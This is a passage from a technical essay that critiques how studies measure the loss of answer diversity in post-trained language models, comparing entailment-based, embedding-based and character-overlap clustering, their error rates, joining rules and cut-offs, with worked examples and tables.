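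| Open problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy. | A different solution or method | Narrowing, if other solutions would work |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective | Agreement with the evidence, or a missing perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Different creative elements | Narrowing |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | A different viewpoint | Consistency, or one view for everyone |

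For questions with one right answer, a higher count can mean more wrong answers. Jain and colleagues found that raising the temperature, or asking models for "different" responses without further explanation, produced about two different answers per question on average, at most one of which could be right. Most of the TruthfulQA questions that Liu used also have one accepted answer, so a higher single-cluster rate there could mean that the model has improved or that it repeats a misconception more reliably. Only checking the answers can distinguish the two.

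Unlike most prompts, requests for a random choice have an exact reference for how many different answers to expect. A fair die with *m* sides shows *m*(1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ) different numbers in *n* rolls on average, which is 4.5 for five rolls of a twenty-sided die. Zhang and colleagues print five such rolls by GPT-4o: 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. These include four different numbers, which is close to the average for a fair die. But all five rolls fall between 13 and 17, and five rolls of a fair die fall within a span that narrow only about 1% of the time. Every notion of sameness clusters these rolls correctly, but the count still misses the problem because it ignores which numbers the model gives.

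Open problems also need a check on quality. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, a user has to tighten a doorknob with unusual screws, without a screwdriver. One answer is to turn the screws with pliers, and another is to wrap a rubber band around the base of the knob. These methods are clearly different, but the rubber band doesn't tighten anything, a limitation stated in the answer. If post-training removed that answer, the count of distinct answers would fall, but the user would lose little.

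Advice is the most ambiguous category. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much variety users want. Someone who asks a legal or medical question twice has good reason to want the same reply both times. But for a question such as which car to buy, the same consistency imposes one view on everyone who asks. A cluster count can't show which consideration should weigh more.

The mix of prompts therefore affects what an average count means. Jain and colleagues classified 44 of the 100 handwritten NoveltyBench prompts as asking for advice or opinions, 23 as asking for creative writing, 16 as having many right answers, and 14 as calling for a random choice. If a model became more consistent in its advice but no less inventive in its stories, its average could drop noticeably, and a reader who saw only the average might conclude that the model had become less creative.

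Jain and colleagues use language models as judges and tell them what counts as a difference in the relevant category, instead of using one general classifier. In a small user study, these judges matched people's labels more closely than the NoveltyBench classifier did. However, the method depends on putting each prompt in the right category. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the researchers' categories for 82% to 86% of prompts, but two smaller open models agreed for only 56% and 46%. The researchers themselves disagreed at first on 11 prompts and had to discuss them, and they dropped six that they couldn't classify.

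The definition of sameness may also affect conclusions about post-training. In preliminary experiments with preference optimization and reinforcement learning, Jain and colleagues found that diversity did not necessarily collapse when they measured it by category. Li and colleagues had found a steep fall with the general classifier. The studies also differ in other ways, so the definition may not explain the different results, but they are a reason to try both definitions on the same answers.

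In *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) tested whether entailment-based measures reflect how many answers a prompt allows. They built 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one clearly allows more answers than the other, such as "Name a land animal" and "What is the fastest land animal?" A measure is correct on a pair if it is higher for the prompt that allows more answers. Across five small post-trained models, semantic entropy was correct on 48% to 58% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

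The models may account for some of this, because both prompts get the same score if a model names the cheetah every time. But for one of the models, a measure based on the spread of embeddings reached 75% where semantic entropy reached 58%, so that model's responses contained information that semantic entropy missed. Long answers may explain the gap. If ten emails always form ten clusters, semantic entropy can barely distinguish "Write an email" from a prompt that also fixes the topic.

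### Computer programs

Entailment is a relation between claims, and many language model outputs don't claim anything. It makes no obvious sense to call a riddle, a poem or a computer program true. An NLI model will still return a label for any two texts.

In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL and collected eleven programs for each problem from each model. When they grouped the programs with a DeBERTa NLI model, more than 80% of the Python and SQL prompts had a single cluster. When they instead asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs, the number of clusters for Python ranged from 1 to 11.

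Entropy over the judge's finer clusters also distinguished correct from incorrect Python programs better than entropy over the NLI clusters did. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 with the judge's clusters. With the NLI clusters, it was between 0.50 and 0.53 for four of the five models, about as good as guessing, and 0.74 for the fifth.

Bouchard and colleagues ran some of the programs to check the judge's clusters. For two of the five models, they looked at Python clusters with at least two members, and in about 96% of these, all the programs gave identical outputs on the test inputs. The judge more often made the opposite mistake of separating equivalent programs, placing between 10% and 18% of the programs with matching outputs outside the main cluster for that output. For SQL they could check only whether each query passed, and up to 45% of the correct queries fell outside the largest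 cluster. Some of those separations may be justified, because a finite set of tests can miss real differences. The judge's counts are therefore probably somewhat too high, especially for SQL, but the NLI model's single cluster is far too coarse.

Entailment fails on programs partly because of the concept and partly because of the classifier. One could restore it by comparing descriptions of what the programs do, so that two programs with the same behavior would match. No general procedure can decide whether behavior is the same for every pair of programs, so any such test is approximate. Bouchard and colleagues use "functional equivalence" to mean sameness of outputs, which is narrower than what Zhang and colleagues mean by it. A slow and a fast way to sort a list have the same outputs, but a programmer may well want to see both.

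A classifier that merges nearly all programs is a serious problem for studies of post-training because it hides changes in diversity. If a base model wrote programs with eight different behaviors and the assistant wrote programs with two, the cluster count could be 1 for both.

### Short factual answers

One could reply that the problems with stories and programs come from using the method outside its intended range. Kuhn and colleagues designed mutual entailment for short factual answers, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same on any sensible definition and a wrong city is clearly different. The NLI model also did well on such answers in their hand check.

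The reply largely holds for phrases of a few words, but today's assistants often answer factual questions in full sentences. Hoche and colleagues sampled twenty answers to each question and paired the shortest correct one with the longest. A typical pair is "Charles Darwin" and a sentence saying he wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. Across 1,000 such pairs, the NLI model's probability of entailment, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29.

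The researchers chose extreme pairs, so this figure overstates the problem for ordinary ones. It also has two causes. The short answer doesn't entail the publication date, and a better classifier wouldn't change that. The NLI model must also have failed to detect many entailments that hold, because the long answer does entail the short one, and the average would have been at least 0.5 if the model had detected this every time.

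One remedy is to loosen the rule. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that handle images and text, has a language model judge entailment in each direction but tells it to ignore differences in the level of detail and compare only the core claims. The two answers about Darwin would then match. This is still called bidirectional entailment, although it is closer to functional equivalence. *Calibrated?* goes further and groups medical answers that recommend the same class of drug. Answers that name different drugs can then count as the same, which may be fine for a question about the general approach to treatment but not for one about which drug to prescribe.

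Hoche and colleagues trained a new model to recognize when two answers state the same fact. They labelled any two correct answers to a question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. Replacing the usual comparison with this model improved error detection in 120 of 126 settings. The labelling rule works because each question is supposed to have one correct answer. For "List a capital city in Africa", the same rule would label Nairobi and Cairo as equivalent, and a classifier that learned this would miss the variety that a diversity study needs to count.

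Mutual entailment can also be useful outside factual questions. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) applied it to practical problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. They had models solve each problem step by step, sampled ten candidates for every step and clustered them by mutual entailment. When annotators judged which of two models had the broader range of ideas, semantic entropy agreed with them moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and better than embedding similarity did (0.49). Each candidate was a single step instead of a whole solution, which leaves less room for incidental detail. The length and form of an answer may therefore matter more to the method than whether the task is factual or creative.

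When a base model answers a factual question with only a name and the post-trained assistant adds a different detail each time, strict entailment inflates the assistant's cluster count. If the count still falls, the fall would, if anything, understate the loss of distinct answers. But if post-training makes answers more uniform in length and detail, the count could fall without any loss of distinct answers.

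## Errors of the entailment models

"Nairobi" and "One African capital is Nairobi" are the same answer to the capitals prompt. Premise 2 is that the NLI model will label such pairs correctly, and it can fail in two ways. A false split puts answers with the same meaning into different clusters, which raises the count and tends to hide a collapse. A false merge puts answers with different meanings into one cluster, which lowers the count and can make a model look collapsed when it isn't. McCabe and colleagues note that frequent false splits, for example over small changes of wording, can make an entropy estimate too high.

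Some unwanted splits occur even when the classifier is correct. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested whether disagreement among a small model's answers can help decide when to pass a question to a larger one. When asked for the capital of Australia, the small model gave several answers that correctly named Canberra but added invented details, such as a wrong region or made-up statistics. The entropy was close to 1, on a scale where 1 means that every answer has its own cluster. The NLI model separated these answers correctly, because two answers don't entail each other if one adds details that the other lacks, so this case belongs to premise 1. Pishehvar and colleagues solved the problem by extracting a short final answer from each response and clustering those, but this method doesn't work for stories, which have no final answer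 to extract.

### Where wrong labels come from

Many NLI models were trained on MultiNLI, a 2018 dataset. Its annotators read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true if the first was true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. A typical training example is therefore a pair of complete sentences, whereas a chatbot's answer may be a single noun or ten paragraphs.

The format of the input can also matter. To give the NLI model the question along with each answer, Pishehvar and colleagues first tried wrapping each answer in a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer". The template lowered the entailment probabilities so much that even nearly identical answers failed to match, and the entropy rose. They attribute this true classifier error to the template being unlike anything in the model's training data, and they turned the template off by default. They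 describe this and the Canberra case as problems they met while building their system and give no error rates for either.

NLI classifiers of the late 2010s were known to rely on shortcuts such as word overlap and negation. A classifier that relies on overlap will merge "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" because they contain exactly the same words. People writing false sentences for the training data often did it by adding "not", so a classifier could learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. It might then split "The seeds are safe to eat" from "Eating the seeds isn't dangerous".

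Numbers and dates still cause errors. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard NLI models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", which is a false split. The models often make the opposite error with dates, merging nearby days written in different formats, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988". Lamb and colleagues avoid both errors by converting numbers to digits and dates to a standard format. Other researchers can do the same with little effort, but only for answers that a program can parse.

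The "neutral" label is hard to define because it covers everything that is neither entailment nor contradiction. Two sentences on unrelated subjects are neutral, and so are two accounts of the same event when each adds a detail. Whether a pair is neutral or contradictory depends on unstated assumptions. "The winner was Kenyan" and "The winner was Ethiopian" contradict each other only if both are about the same race. Confusing neutral with contradiction changes the NLI diversity score but not the cluster count, which depends only on which pairs are labeled entailment.

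People also sometimes disagree about whether one sentence entails another. Some readers would accept that "She works in Nairobi" follows from "She has an office in Nairobi", and others wouldn't. If the training data records only one label for such a pair, the classifier learns to treat that label as correct despite the disagreement. People checking its output by hand can disagree in the same way, so its error rate is only clear for pairs on which nearly everyone would agree.

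Long answers can cause a different kind of error. Many NLI models are set up to take about 512 tokens of input, including both texts. If the software cuts off the rest, two stories with the same opening and different endings may look identical, and an assistant could seem collapsed merely because it begins all its stories the same way. McCabe and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting answers to 100 tokens, but that limit is too short for studying essays.

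### Comparisons with clusters made by people

McCabe and colleagues compared several clustering methods with a person's grouping of answers. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions that ask for one answer but have several correct ones, such as "Name a continent on Earth". An annotator removed duplicates and questions with only one correct answer, leaving 131 questions. GPT-4o-mini then answered each question 100 times, and an annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

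The NLI model, a version of DeBERTa, received only the answers, while the language model judge, GPT-4o-mini, also received the question. The other methods grouped answers by the distance between their embeddings. Most used a fixed radius, and a larger radius merges more answers. This table gives the average agreement with the annotator on questions where the annotator found more than one meaning.

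| Clustering method | Pair agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, language model judge | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, NLI model without the question | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
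| Embeddings, no fixed radius | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Pair agreement is the share of answer pairs that the method and the annotator treat alike, either together or apart. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, so at an agreement of 0.85 the method gets about 740 wrong. The Fowlkes–Mallows index uses only the pairs that the method or the annotator put together. It is the geometric mean of the share of the method's pairs that the annotator also put together and the share of the annotator's pairs that the method also put together. Normalized mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other.

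The first two measures can be high even when a method misses an answer entirely. Suppose 90 answers say Asia and 10 say Europe, and a method puts all 100 in one cluster. Its pair agreement is 0.82 and its Fowlkes–Mallows index is 0.90, because most pairs are Asia with Asia, but its mutual information is 0. The third measure is therefore the most informative for a study of collapse, and the language model judge did better on it than the NLI model. Embeddings with a small radius did about as well as the judge, but their score fell quickly as the radius grew.

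McCabe and colleagues chose the NLI model without the question for their other experiments because it performed about as well as the language model judge and cost less. That supports using a small model over a large one, but it doesn't show that the question is unnecessary in general. Their test questions mostly ask for names, and "Asia" is easy to tell from "Europe" without context. If the question were "Did the treaty pass?", an NLI model that saw only the answers would have no basis for matching "Yes" with "It was ratified".

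The comparison has other limits. A single annotator sorted the answers, so agreement between annotators is unknown. Most answers were one or a few words long, and all came from one post-trained model. The scores combine false splits and false merges, so they can't show whether the NLI model's counts were too high or too low.

### Two audits, and a figure that changed its meaning

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used a language model to group 16 answers to each question by meaning. They acknowledge that the model could make both kinds of error, but defend the method by citing an accuracy of about 94% for clustering by a language model judge. They take this figure from Lamb and colleagues, who measured something else.

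Lamb and colleagues audited clusters made by a large DeBERTa NLI model. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and sampled ten answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Claude 4.5 then checked whether every cluster contained only equivalent answers and whether different clusters had different meanings. After reviewing its verdicts by hand, the researchers put the clustering's accuracy at 94%. Claude only checked the clusters, so this figure isn't evidence about clusters that a language model makes. McCabe and colleagues' comparison does provide such evidence, and their language-model judge agreed with the annotator on 84% of pairs.

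The 94% figure is encouraging for NLI models on short answers, with some reservations. If it refers to questions, the margin of error is about ±5 percentage points. The reviewers started from Claude's verdicts, so they may have missed errors they would have found on their own. The prompts also contained ten examples meant to keep the answers short.

Most of the errors were false splits among refusals. The entailment models put answers that all amounted to "I don't know", many of them long, into separate clusters. This matters for studies of post-training because a language model that learns to decline more often and at greater length will produce more of these splits. Matta and colleagues avoid the problem by instructing the judge to label every such answer "Unknown".

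*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) looked for false merges instead. Eight open-weight models, including GLM 5 and two Qwen3 models, answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A small NLI model merged 9,812 pairs of answers. One rater examined 200 of these pairs and found 175 of the merges acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 were pairs of short, distinct names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", which are different fruits. Word overlap might explain that merge, but it can't explain the merge of "Bagpuss" and "Casper".

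Those 16 pairs are 8% of the sample, and the true share is probably between 5% and 13%. At the sample's rate, the model would have made roughly 800 wrong merges, or about 0.3% of the study's 297,463 pairs of answers. Both percentages describe the same errors, so a reader needs to know whether an error rate refers to all pairs or only to merged ones. Chejarla didn't audit the pairs that stayed apart, so the number of false splits is unknown. The study suggests that a larger NLI model would avoid most of the wrong merges, but model size also affects the cluster count in other ways.

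Chejarla also tested a simpler rule, which grouped answers only if they were identical after ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. For these short answers, it worked slightly better than entailment. Switching from this rule to entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on the two sets of questions. Chejarla didn't test whether the wrong merges caused the drop.

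### How small errors add up

An error rate that sounds low for one pair can have a large effect on ten answers. Suppose that all ten answers to a prompt mean the same, and that each comparison with the first answer wrongly fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. All ten stay together only if all nine comparisons succeed, which has a probability of

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39.

If every prompt in a study were like this, the researchers would measure a single-cluster rate of 39% when the true rate was 100%. Even a decent classifier can have a failure probability of about 0.1, because each comparison needs the right label in both directions. A classifier that independently misses 5% of entailments in each direction will fail on almost 10% of pairs.

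The next table gives the results for other error rates. For the average count, it assumes that comparisons with later clusters fail equally often.

| Chance that a comparison wrongly fails | Measured single-cluster rate (true rate 100%) | Measured average count (true count 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 63% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 39% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 13% | 2.0 |

Errors distort the single-cluster rate much more than the average cluster count, because one false split stops a prompt from counting as single-cluster. If Lamb and colleagues' 94% means that 94 of 100 questions had no error, the error rate per comparison would be below 1%. Even then, if every prompt truly had one cluster, the measured single-cluster rate would be several points below 100%.

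Real errors are not independent. An NLI model gives the same label each time it compares the same two texts, and something odd in the first answer may cause all nine comparisons to fail. If the comparisons always succeeded or failed together, the measured rate in the example would be 90% instead of 39%. The actual measured rate is probably between these two values.

False merges affect rare answers most. If nine answers are "kiwi" and the tenth is "kiwano", one wrong merge turns two clusters into one. When two answers are equally common and appear in many wordings, it would take several separate errors together to hide one of them. But if the answers always use the same two words, the entailment model can make the same error in every comparison and hide even a common answer.

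Comparing training stages is even more sensitive to these errors, because their rates may differ between stages. Suppose that half of the prompts have a single meaning both before and after post-training, and that the NLI model makes no false merges. If entailment comparisons wrongly fail 10% of the time for the base model and 2% of the time for the assistant, the measured single-cluster rate rises from 19% to 42%, an apparent collapse in diversity even though the true rate stays at 50%. If the error rates were reversed, a true rise from 10% to 50% would be measured as a rise from 8% to 19%.

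Either pattern is plausible. Kuhn and colleagues' NLI model was much less accurate on incoherent text, which a base model is more likely to write, while long refusals and varied phrasing are more typical of an assistant. The available checks don't show which effect is larger, because Kuhn and colleagues tested base models and McCabe, Lamb and Chejarla tested post-trained ones, with different classifiers and questions. Researchers comparing two stages could check this by labelling pairs of answers from each. Around 150 pairs with the same meaning from each stage would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as that between error rates of 2% and 10%.

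## Thresholds and rules for joining clusters

Premise 3 is that the result doesn't depend on how a program turns the NLI model's labels into groups. With perfect labels, this would be true of strict mutual entailment, because it is transitive: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Kuhn and colleagues rely on this when they compare a new answer with only one member of each cluster. But a real classifier scores each pair separately, so its labels can be inconsistent. It can match A with B and B with C but not A with C, because two differences too small to change the label can add up to one that does.

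### A chain of three answers

Suppose a model is asked when a television service launched and gives three answers: "in the autumn of 1998" (A), "late in 1998" (B) and "in December 1998" (C). An NLI model might match A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

If the program compares each answer with only the first member of each cluster, the number of clusters depends on the order of the answers. Suppose answer B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other. If B comes first, A and C both join it, giving one cluster. If A or C comes first, B joins one of them and the other stays separate, giving two. In a random order, B comes first a third of the time, so the average count is 1.67.

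Another rule links every matching pair and counts each connected group as one cluster. Here it gives one cluster regardless of the order of the answers, because B connects A to C. A third rule, which requires every pair in a cluster to match, gives two clusters. The continuous count of Lin and colleagues is 1.5 when similarity is set to 1 for the matching pairs and 0 for A and C.

The gap between the two cluster counts grows with the length of the chain. In a chain of ten answers where each matches only its neighbors, linking gives one cluster and the first-member rule gives four or five.

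All of these counts come from the same labels, so the labels don't show which rule is better. Researchers use several rules. Hoche and colleagues describe comparison with existing clusters as the usual method, and *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) uses the first-member version. *Propaganda AI* (2025) also uses that version, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but its printed procedure lets a later cluster take an answer that already belongs to an earlier one. This can change the entropy but not the number of clusters. If the program receives three copies of A, then C, then six copies of B, the usual first-member version produces clusters of nine and one, with an entropy of 0.33 nats. The *Propaganda AI* procedure produces clusters of three and seven, with an entropy of 0.61 nats.

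*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) removes the dependence on sampling order by processing answers from most to least probable. It compares each answer with the most probable member of every cluster and chooses the best match instead of the first. The method still assumes transitivity, as the paper acknowledges, and it needs the model's probabilities. Researchers who have only the text can cluster the answers in many random orders and average the cluster counts.

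### What linking does to errors

Linking is good at preventing false splits. In the earlier example, ten answers share one meaning and each comparison wrongly fails with probability 0.1. The first-member rule keeps all ten together only 39% of the time, and the rule that requires every pair to match does so only 0.9% of the time (0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.009). Linking almost always keeps them together, because an answer that fails to match one of the others can still connect through the rest. It would do so 98% of the time even if each comparison failed with probability 0.5.

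Most of the false splits in the audit by Lamb and colleagues were among long refusals, and linking might repair some of them. If a plain "I don't know" matches several wordy refusals that don't match each other, linking will put them all in one cluster. But linking can't help when an answer matches none of the others.

False merges are the price. Suppose now that ten answers all mean different things and that the NLI model wrongly matches any given pair with probability 0.02. There are 45 pairs, so the chance of escaping every false match is

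0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 0.40.

The first-member rule does no better in this case, because it also compares all 45 pairs. The two rules differ when some answers mean the same, because linking then merges two groups completely after one false match between them. This table gives the chance of too few clusters, assuming independent errors and no false splits.

| True groups among ten answers | First-member rule | Linking |
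|---|---|---|
| Ten different answers | 60% | 60% |
| Nine alike, one different | 2% | 17% |
| Five of one, five of another | Almost 0% | 40% |

In the last row, 25 pairs span the two groups, and linking fails if the NLI model gets any of them wrong. Under the first-member rule, a single false match puts one answer in the wrong cluster but leaves the count at two.

This can make a model appear to have collapsed onto one answer. Suppose post-training took a model from ten different answers per prompt to two equally common ones. The true single-cluster rate is zero at both stages, but with a 2% error rate, linking would give a rate of about zero for the base model and 40% for the assistant. The assistant has lost variety in this example, but it still has two answers to the prompts where linking finds only one.

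Some studies add safeguards against merging answers or claims that don't belong together. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025), a study of errors in answering questions about medical images, links all answers that entail each other but filters out contradictions so that opposites don't merge. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) clusters factual claims instead of whole answers. A claim joins a cluster if it matches at least one member, and a second algorithm, DBSCAN, then breaks up the larger clusters. DBSCAN finds dense groups, so it can split a chain where only a few claims connect its parts. Its settings also become part of the definition of a cluster.

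For questions with a known answer, *Credal Large Language Models* uses a simple check for false merges, reporting how often a cluster contains both an answer that matches the reference and one that doesn't. This check misses merges of two different wrong answers and can't detect false splits.

Hoche and colleagues describe kernel language entropy, a method that doesn't use clusters. It turns the entailment scores into a weighted network and computes an entropy from the whole network. It needs no joining rule, but it produces an uncertainty score, which a reader can't interpret as a number of different answers.

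### From probabilities to a match

Researchers also have to decide how to use the NLI model's probabilities to judge whether two outputs match. Kuhn and colleagues require "entailment" to be the most probable label in both directions. With three labels, entailment can be the most probable at just over one third, so a cut-off of 0.5 in each direction is slightly stricter.

The next table applies five rules to two invented pairs of answers. In the first pair, "Nairobi, the capital of Kenya" entails "Nairobi" with probability 0.90. In the reverse direction, the probabilities are 0.40 for entailment, 0.55 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. In the second pair, they are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 in both directions.

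| Rule for a match | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment is the most probable label in both directions | No | Yes |
| Entailment has at least 0.5 in both directions | No | No |
| The two entailment probabilities average at least 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions | Yes | Yes |
| One direction is labelled entailment and neither contradiction | Yes | Yes |

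The first two rules differ only when the classifier is unsure. The last rule, which Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, is looser in a more important way, because it isn't transitive even when every label is correct. "1 October 1998" and "15 November 1998" both entail "1998", so each matches it, but the two dates contradict each other. Linking all matching answers would put both dates in the same cluster as "1998". A contradiction filter can keep the dates apart, but another rule is then needed to assign "1998" to one of their clusters.

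*VISTA* combines linking with a judge that ignores differences in detail. There are good reasons for both choices, but both lower the cluster count, so a low count from such a procedure is weaker evidence of collapse than the same count from a strict one.

Gautam and colleagues have a version that groups answers by embedding similarity, with a cut-off tuned automatically to separate right from wrong answers as well as possible. This cut-off may merge different answers when the difference doesn't help predict a mistake. A study of diversity would do better to tune the cut-off on pairs of answers that people have labelled as the same or different.

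### One model, three kinds of clustering

*The Alignment Tax* shows how much the method matters on real answers. Liu grouped post-trained models' answers to TruthfulQA questions in three ways.

The main method, character overlap, takes the distinct pairs of adjacent characters in two answers and divides the number that occur in both by the number that occur in either. It links the answers if the result is at least 0.4, then counts the connected groups. These links often don't reflect meaning. If spaces count as characters, "The seeds are safe to eat" and "The seeds are not safe to eat" have an overlap of 0.84, so the method would link them despite their opposite meanings. It wouldn't link "Nairobi" and "The city of Nairobi is an African capital", which have an overlap of only 0.18.

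The second method uses embeddings and joins groups of answers when the average cosine similarity between them is at least 0.85. The third links two answers when entailment meets a cut-off of 0.5 in both directions, using NLI models of three sizes, from 70 million to 435 million parameters. The single-cluster rates are for ten answers per question.

| Method | 200 questions | All 790 questions |
|---|---|---|
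| NLI model, 70 million parameters | 6.5% | Not run |
| NLI model, 184 million parameters | 6.0% | Not run |
| NLI model, 435 million parameters | 9.0% | Not run |
| Character overlap | 28.5% | 40.0% |
| Embeddings | 71.5% | 79.0% |

Liu concludes that the finding doesn't depend on the clustering method, since some questions have a single cluster under every method. Liu also calls character overlap the most conservative of the measures and infers from the higher embedding rate that the headline figures, if anything, understate the collapse. But the NLI models give much lower rates. Of the 200 questions, between 12 and 18 had a single cluster under the NLI models, compared with 57 under character overlap and 143 under embeddings.

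Liu's explanation is that the NLI models too often treat paraphrases as different answers. Scattered errors are unlikely to be the whole reason, because linking hides most of them. Consistent errors could also contribute, as could real differences in detail, which a strict rule is supposed to separate.

In a follow-up test, Liu took 30 questions whose answers formed a single embedding cluster and checked pairs of those answers with the 184-million-parameter NLI model. On average, only 19.0% of the pairs entailed each other, compared with 9.2% for 20 questions whose answers formed several embedding clusters. Liu attributes the low figures to long answers that share a core but differ in supporting details. For example, all ten answers about swallowing watermelon seeds said the seeds pass through harmlessly, but they elaborated in different ways.

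This is a fair defense of the embedding clusters as groups of answers with the same core. But it implies that the methods measure different things, which makes it hard to count them as independent confirmations of one finding. Embedding-based clustering can also merge answers that should stay separate. In Hoche and colleagues' test, the true and false versions of an answer had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, above Liu's cut-off, although similarities from different embedding models aren't directly comparable.

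For 322 of the 790 questions, the answers formed several clusters by character overlap but only one by embeddings. Only a person reading the answers could tell whether they were paraphrases or the embedding cut-off had merged different answers. Liu takes the pattern as a sign of quality, arguing that a cut-off that merged different answers would agree with character overlap. The opposite seems more likely, because a cut-off that merges too much would produce one cluster where other methods find several.

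Agreement is better in the other direction. The published percentages imply that about 302 of the 316 questions with a single cluster by character overlap also had a single cluster by embeddings. These questions are probably the clearest cases of repetition, although near-identical texts will almost necessarily score high on both measures.

Liu also left out a rule for keeping contradictory answers apart, arguing that questions with a single cluster have no contradictions to find. This argument is circular because Liu assumes the clusters are correct to show that they need no check. Character overlap can put a claim and its denial in the same cluster, as the sentences about seeds illustrate.

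### Does a larger NLI model change the count?

Liu's largest NLI model produced an average of 4.68 clusters per question, while the two smaller ones produced 5.44 and 5.42. Clustering by character overlap produced 3.58. The largest model thus merged somewhat more than the two smaller ones, but going from 70 million to 184 million parameters made almost no difference, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

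Liu puts more weight on error detection, where semantic entropy from all three NLI models had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. The paper attributes this to uniform answers, which no NLI model could turn into varied ones. That explanation would fit if most questions had a single cluster, but these NLI models found more than one for over 90% of the questions, so their entropy scores did vary. The result could have other explanations. Language models often repeat popular misconceptions on TruthfulQA, and unimportant differences in detail can add clusters to correct answers.

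Liu compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B only by character overlap. By that method, the single-cluster rate on these 200 questions rises by 27.5 percentage points after post-training. Under Liu's entailment method, the post-trained rate is at most 9%, so the rise could be at most 9 points.

### Embedding models and cut-offs

The results differ even more between methods for Mistral-7B-Instruct. When grouped by character overlap, its answers formed a single cluster for 1.0% of 200 questions. Liu then grouped its answers to 50 TruthfulQA questions with two embedding models, at the usual cut-off of 0.85. The answers formed a single cluster for 78% of the questions with Qwen3-Embedding and 92% with Nomic-embed-text.

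The choice of similarity measure affects comparisons between models. By character overlap, the single-cluster rate is 28.5% for Qwen3-14B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B, which Liu takes as evidence that the severity of the collapse varies widely between model families. By embeddings, the rate for Mistral-7B is 78%, close to the 71.5% and 79.0% in the main comparison, which appears to use Qwen3-14B. Much of the apparent difference between the families may therefore come from the measure, although the sets of questions also differ.

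The next table shows how the embedding rates change with the cut-off. WebQuestions is a set of factual questions taken from web searches.

| Answers | Cut-off 0.80 | Cut-off 0.85 | Cut-off 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 50 TruthfulQA questions, Qwen3-Embedding | 94% | 78% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B, 50 TruthfulQA questions, Nomic-embed-text | 98% | 92% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B, 200 WebQuestions questions | 77.5% | 58.0% | 34.0% |
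| All 790 TruthfulQA questions, according to the paper's text | 60% | 79% | 92% |

In the first row, the same model appears to repeat itself nearly always when the cut-off is 0.85 but seldom when it is 0.90. Answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their similarity scores probably fall in a narrow band, where a small change in the cut-off reclassifies many pairs. The band also differs between embedding models, so researchers who switch models need to set the cut-off again.

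The last row changes in the wrong direction. When two answers merge only if their similarity reaches the cut-off, raising it can only remove matches, so the single-cluster rate must fall or stay the same. The paper's tables and appendix follow this pattern, but the text describing the main experiment has the rate rising. The text and appendix also disagree on character overlap. The text gives 28%, 40% and 55% at cut-offs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, while the appendix has the rate falling from 59% at 0.2 to 28.7% at 0.6. Both can't be right, since a steadily falling rate can't be 28% at 0.3 and 40% at 0.4. The rising figures are probably a mistake, because only the falling ones fit the rule Liu describes. This is a problem because Liu cites the rising figures to show that the result is robust and to justify the cut-off of 0.4.

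A smaller experiment shows that the choice of cut-off can decide the conclusion. Liu ran Mistral-7B on 30 questions with 4-bit and 8-bit weights and grouped the answers by character overlap. At a cut-off of 0.6, the single-cluster rate was 63.3% with 4-bit weights and 26.7% with 8-bit weights. At 0.7, both rates were 6.7%. Liu concludes from the second comparison that the precision of the weights makes no difference and says clusters are meaningful at 0.7, yet the headline results use 0.4. The 63.3% is also hard to reconcile with the 1.0% for the same model on 200 questions, since the 1.0% comes from the looser cut-off of 0.4 and should be the higher of the two. The two experiments may have used different questions or answer lengths.

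### Agreement on which prompts collapse

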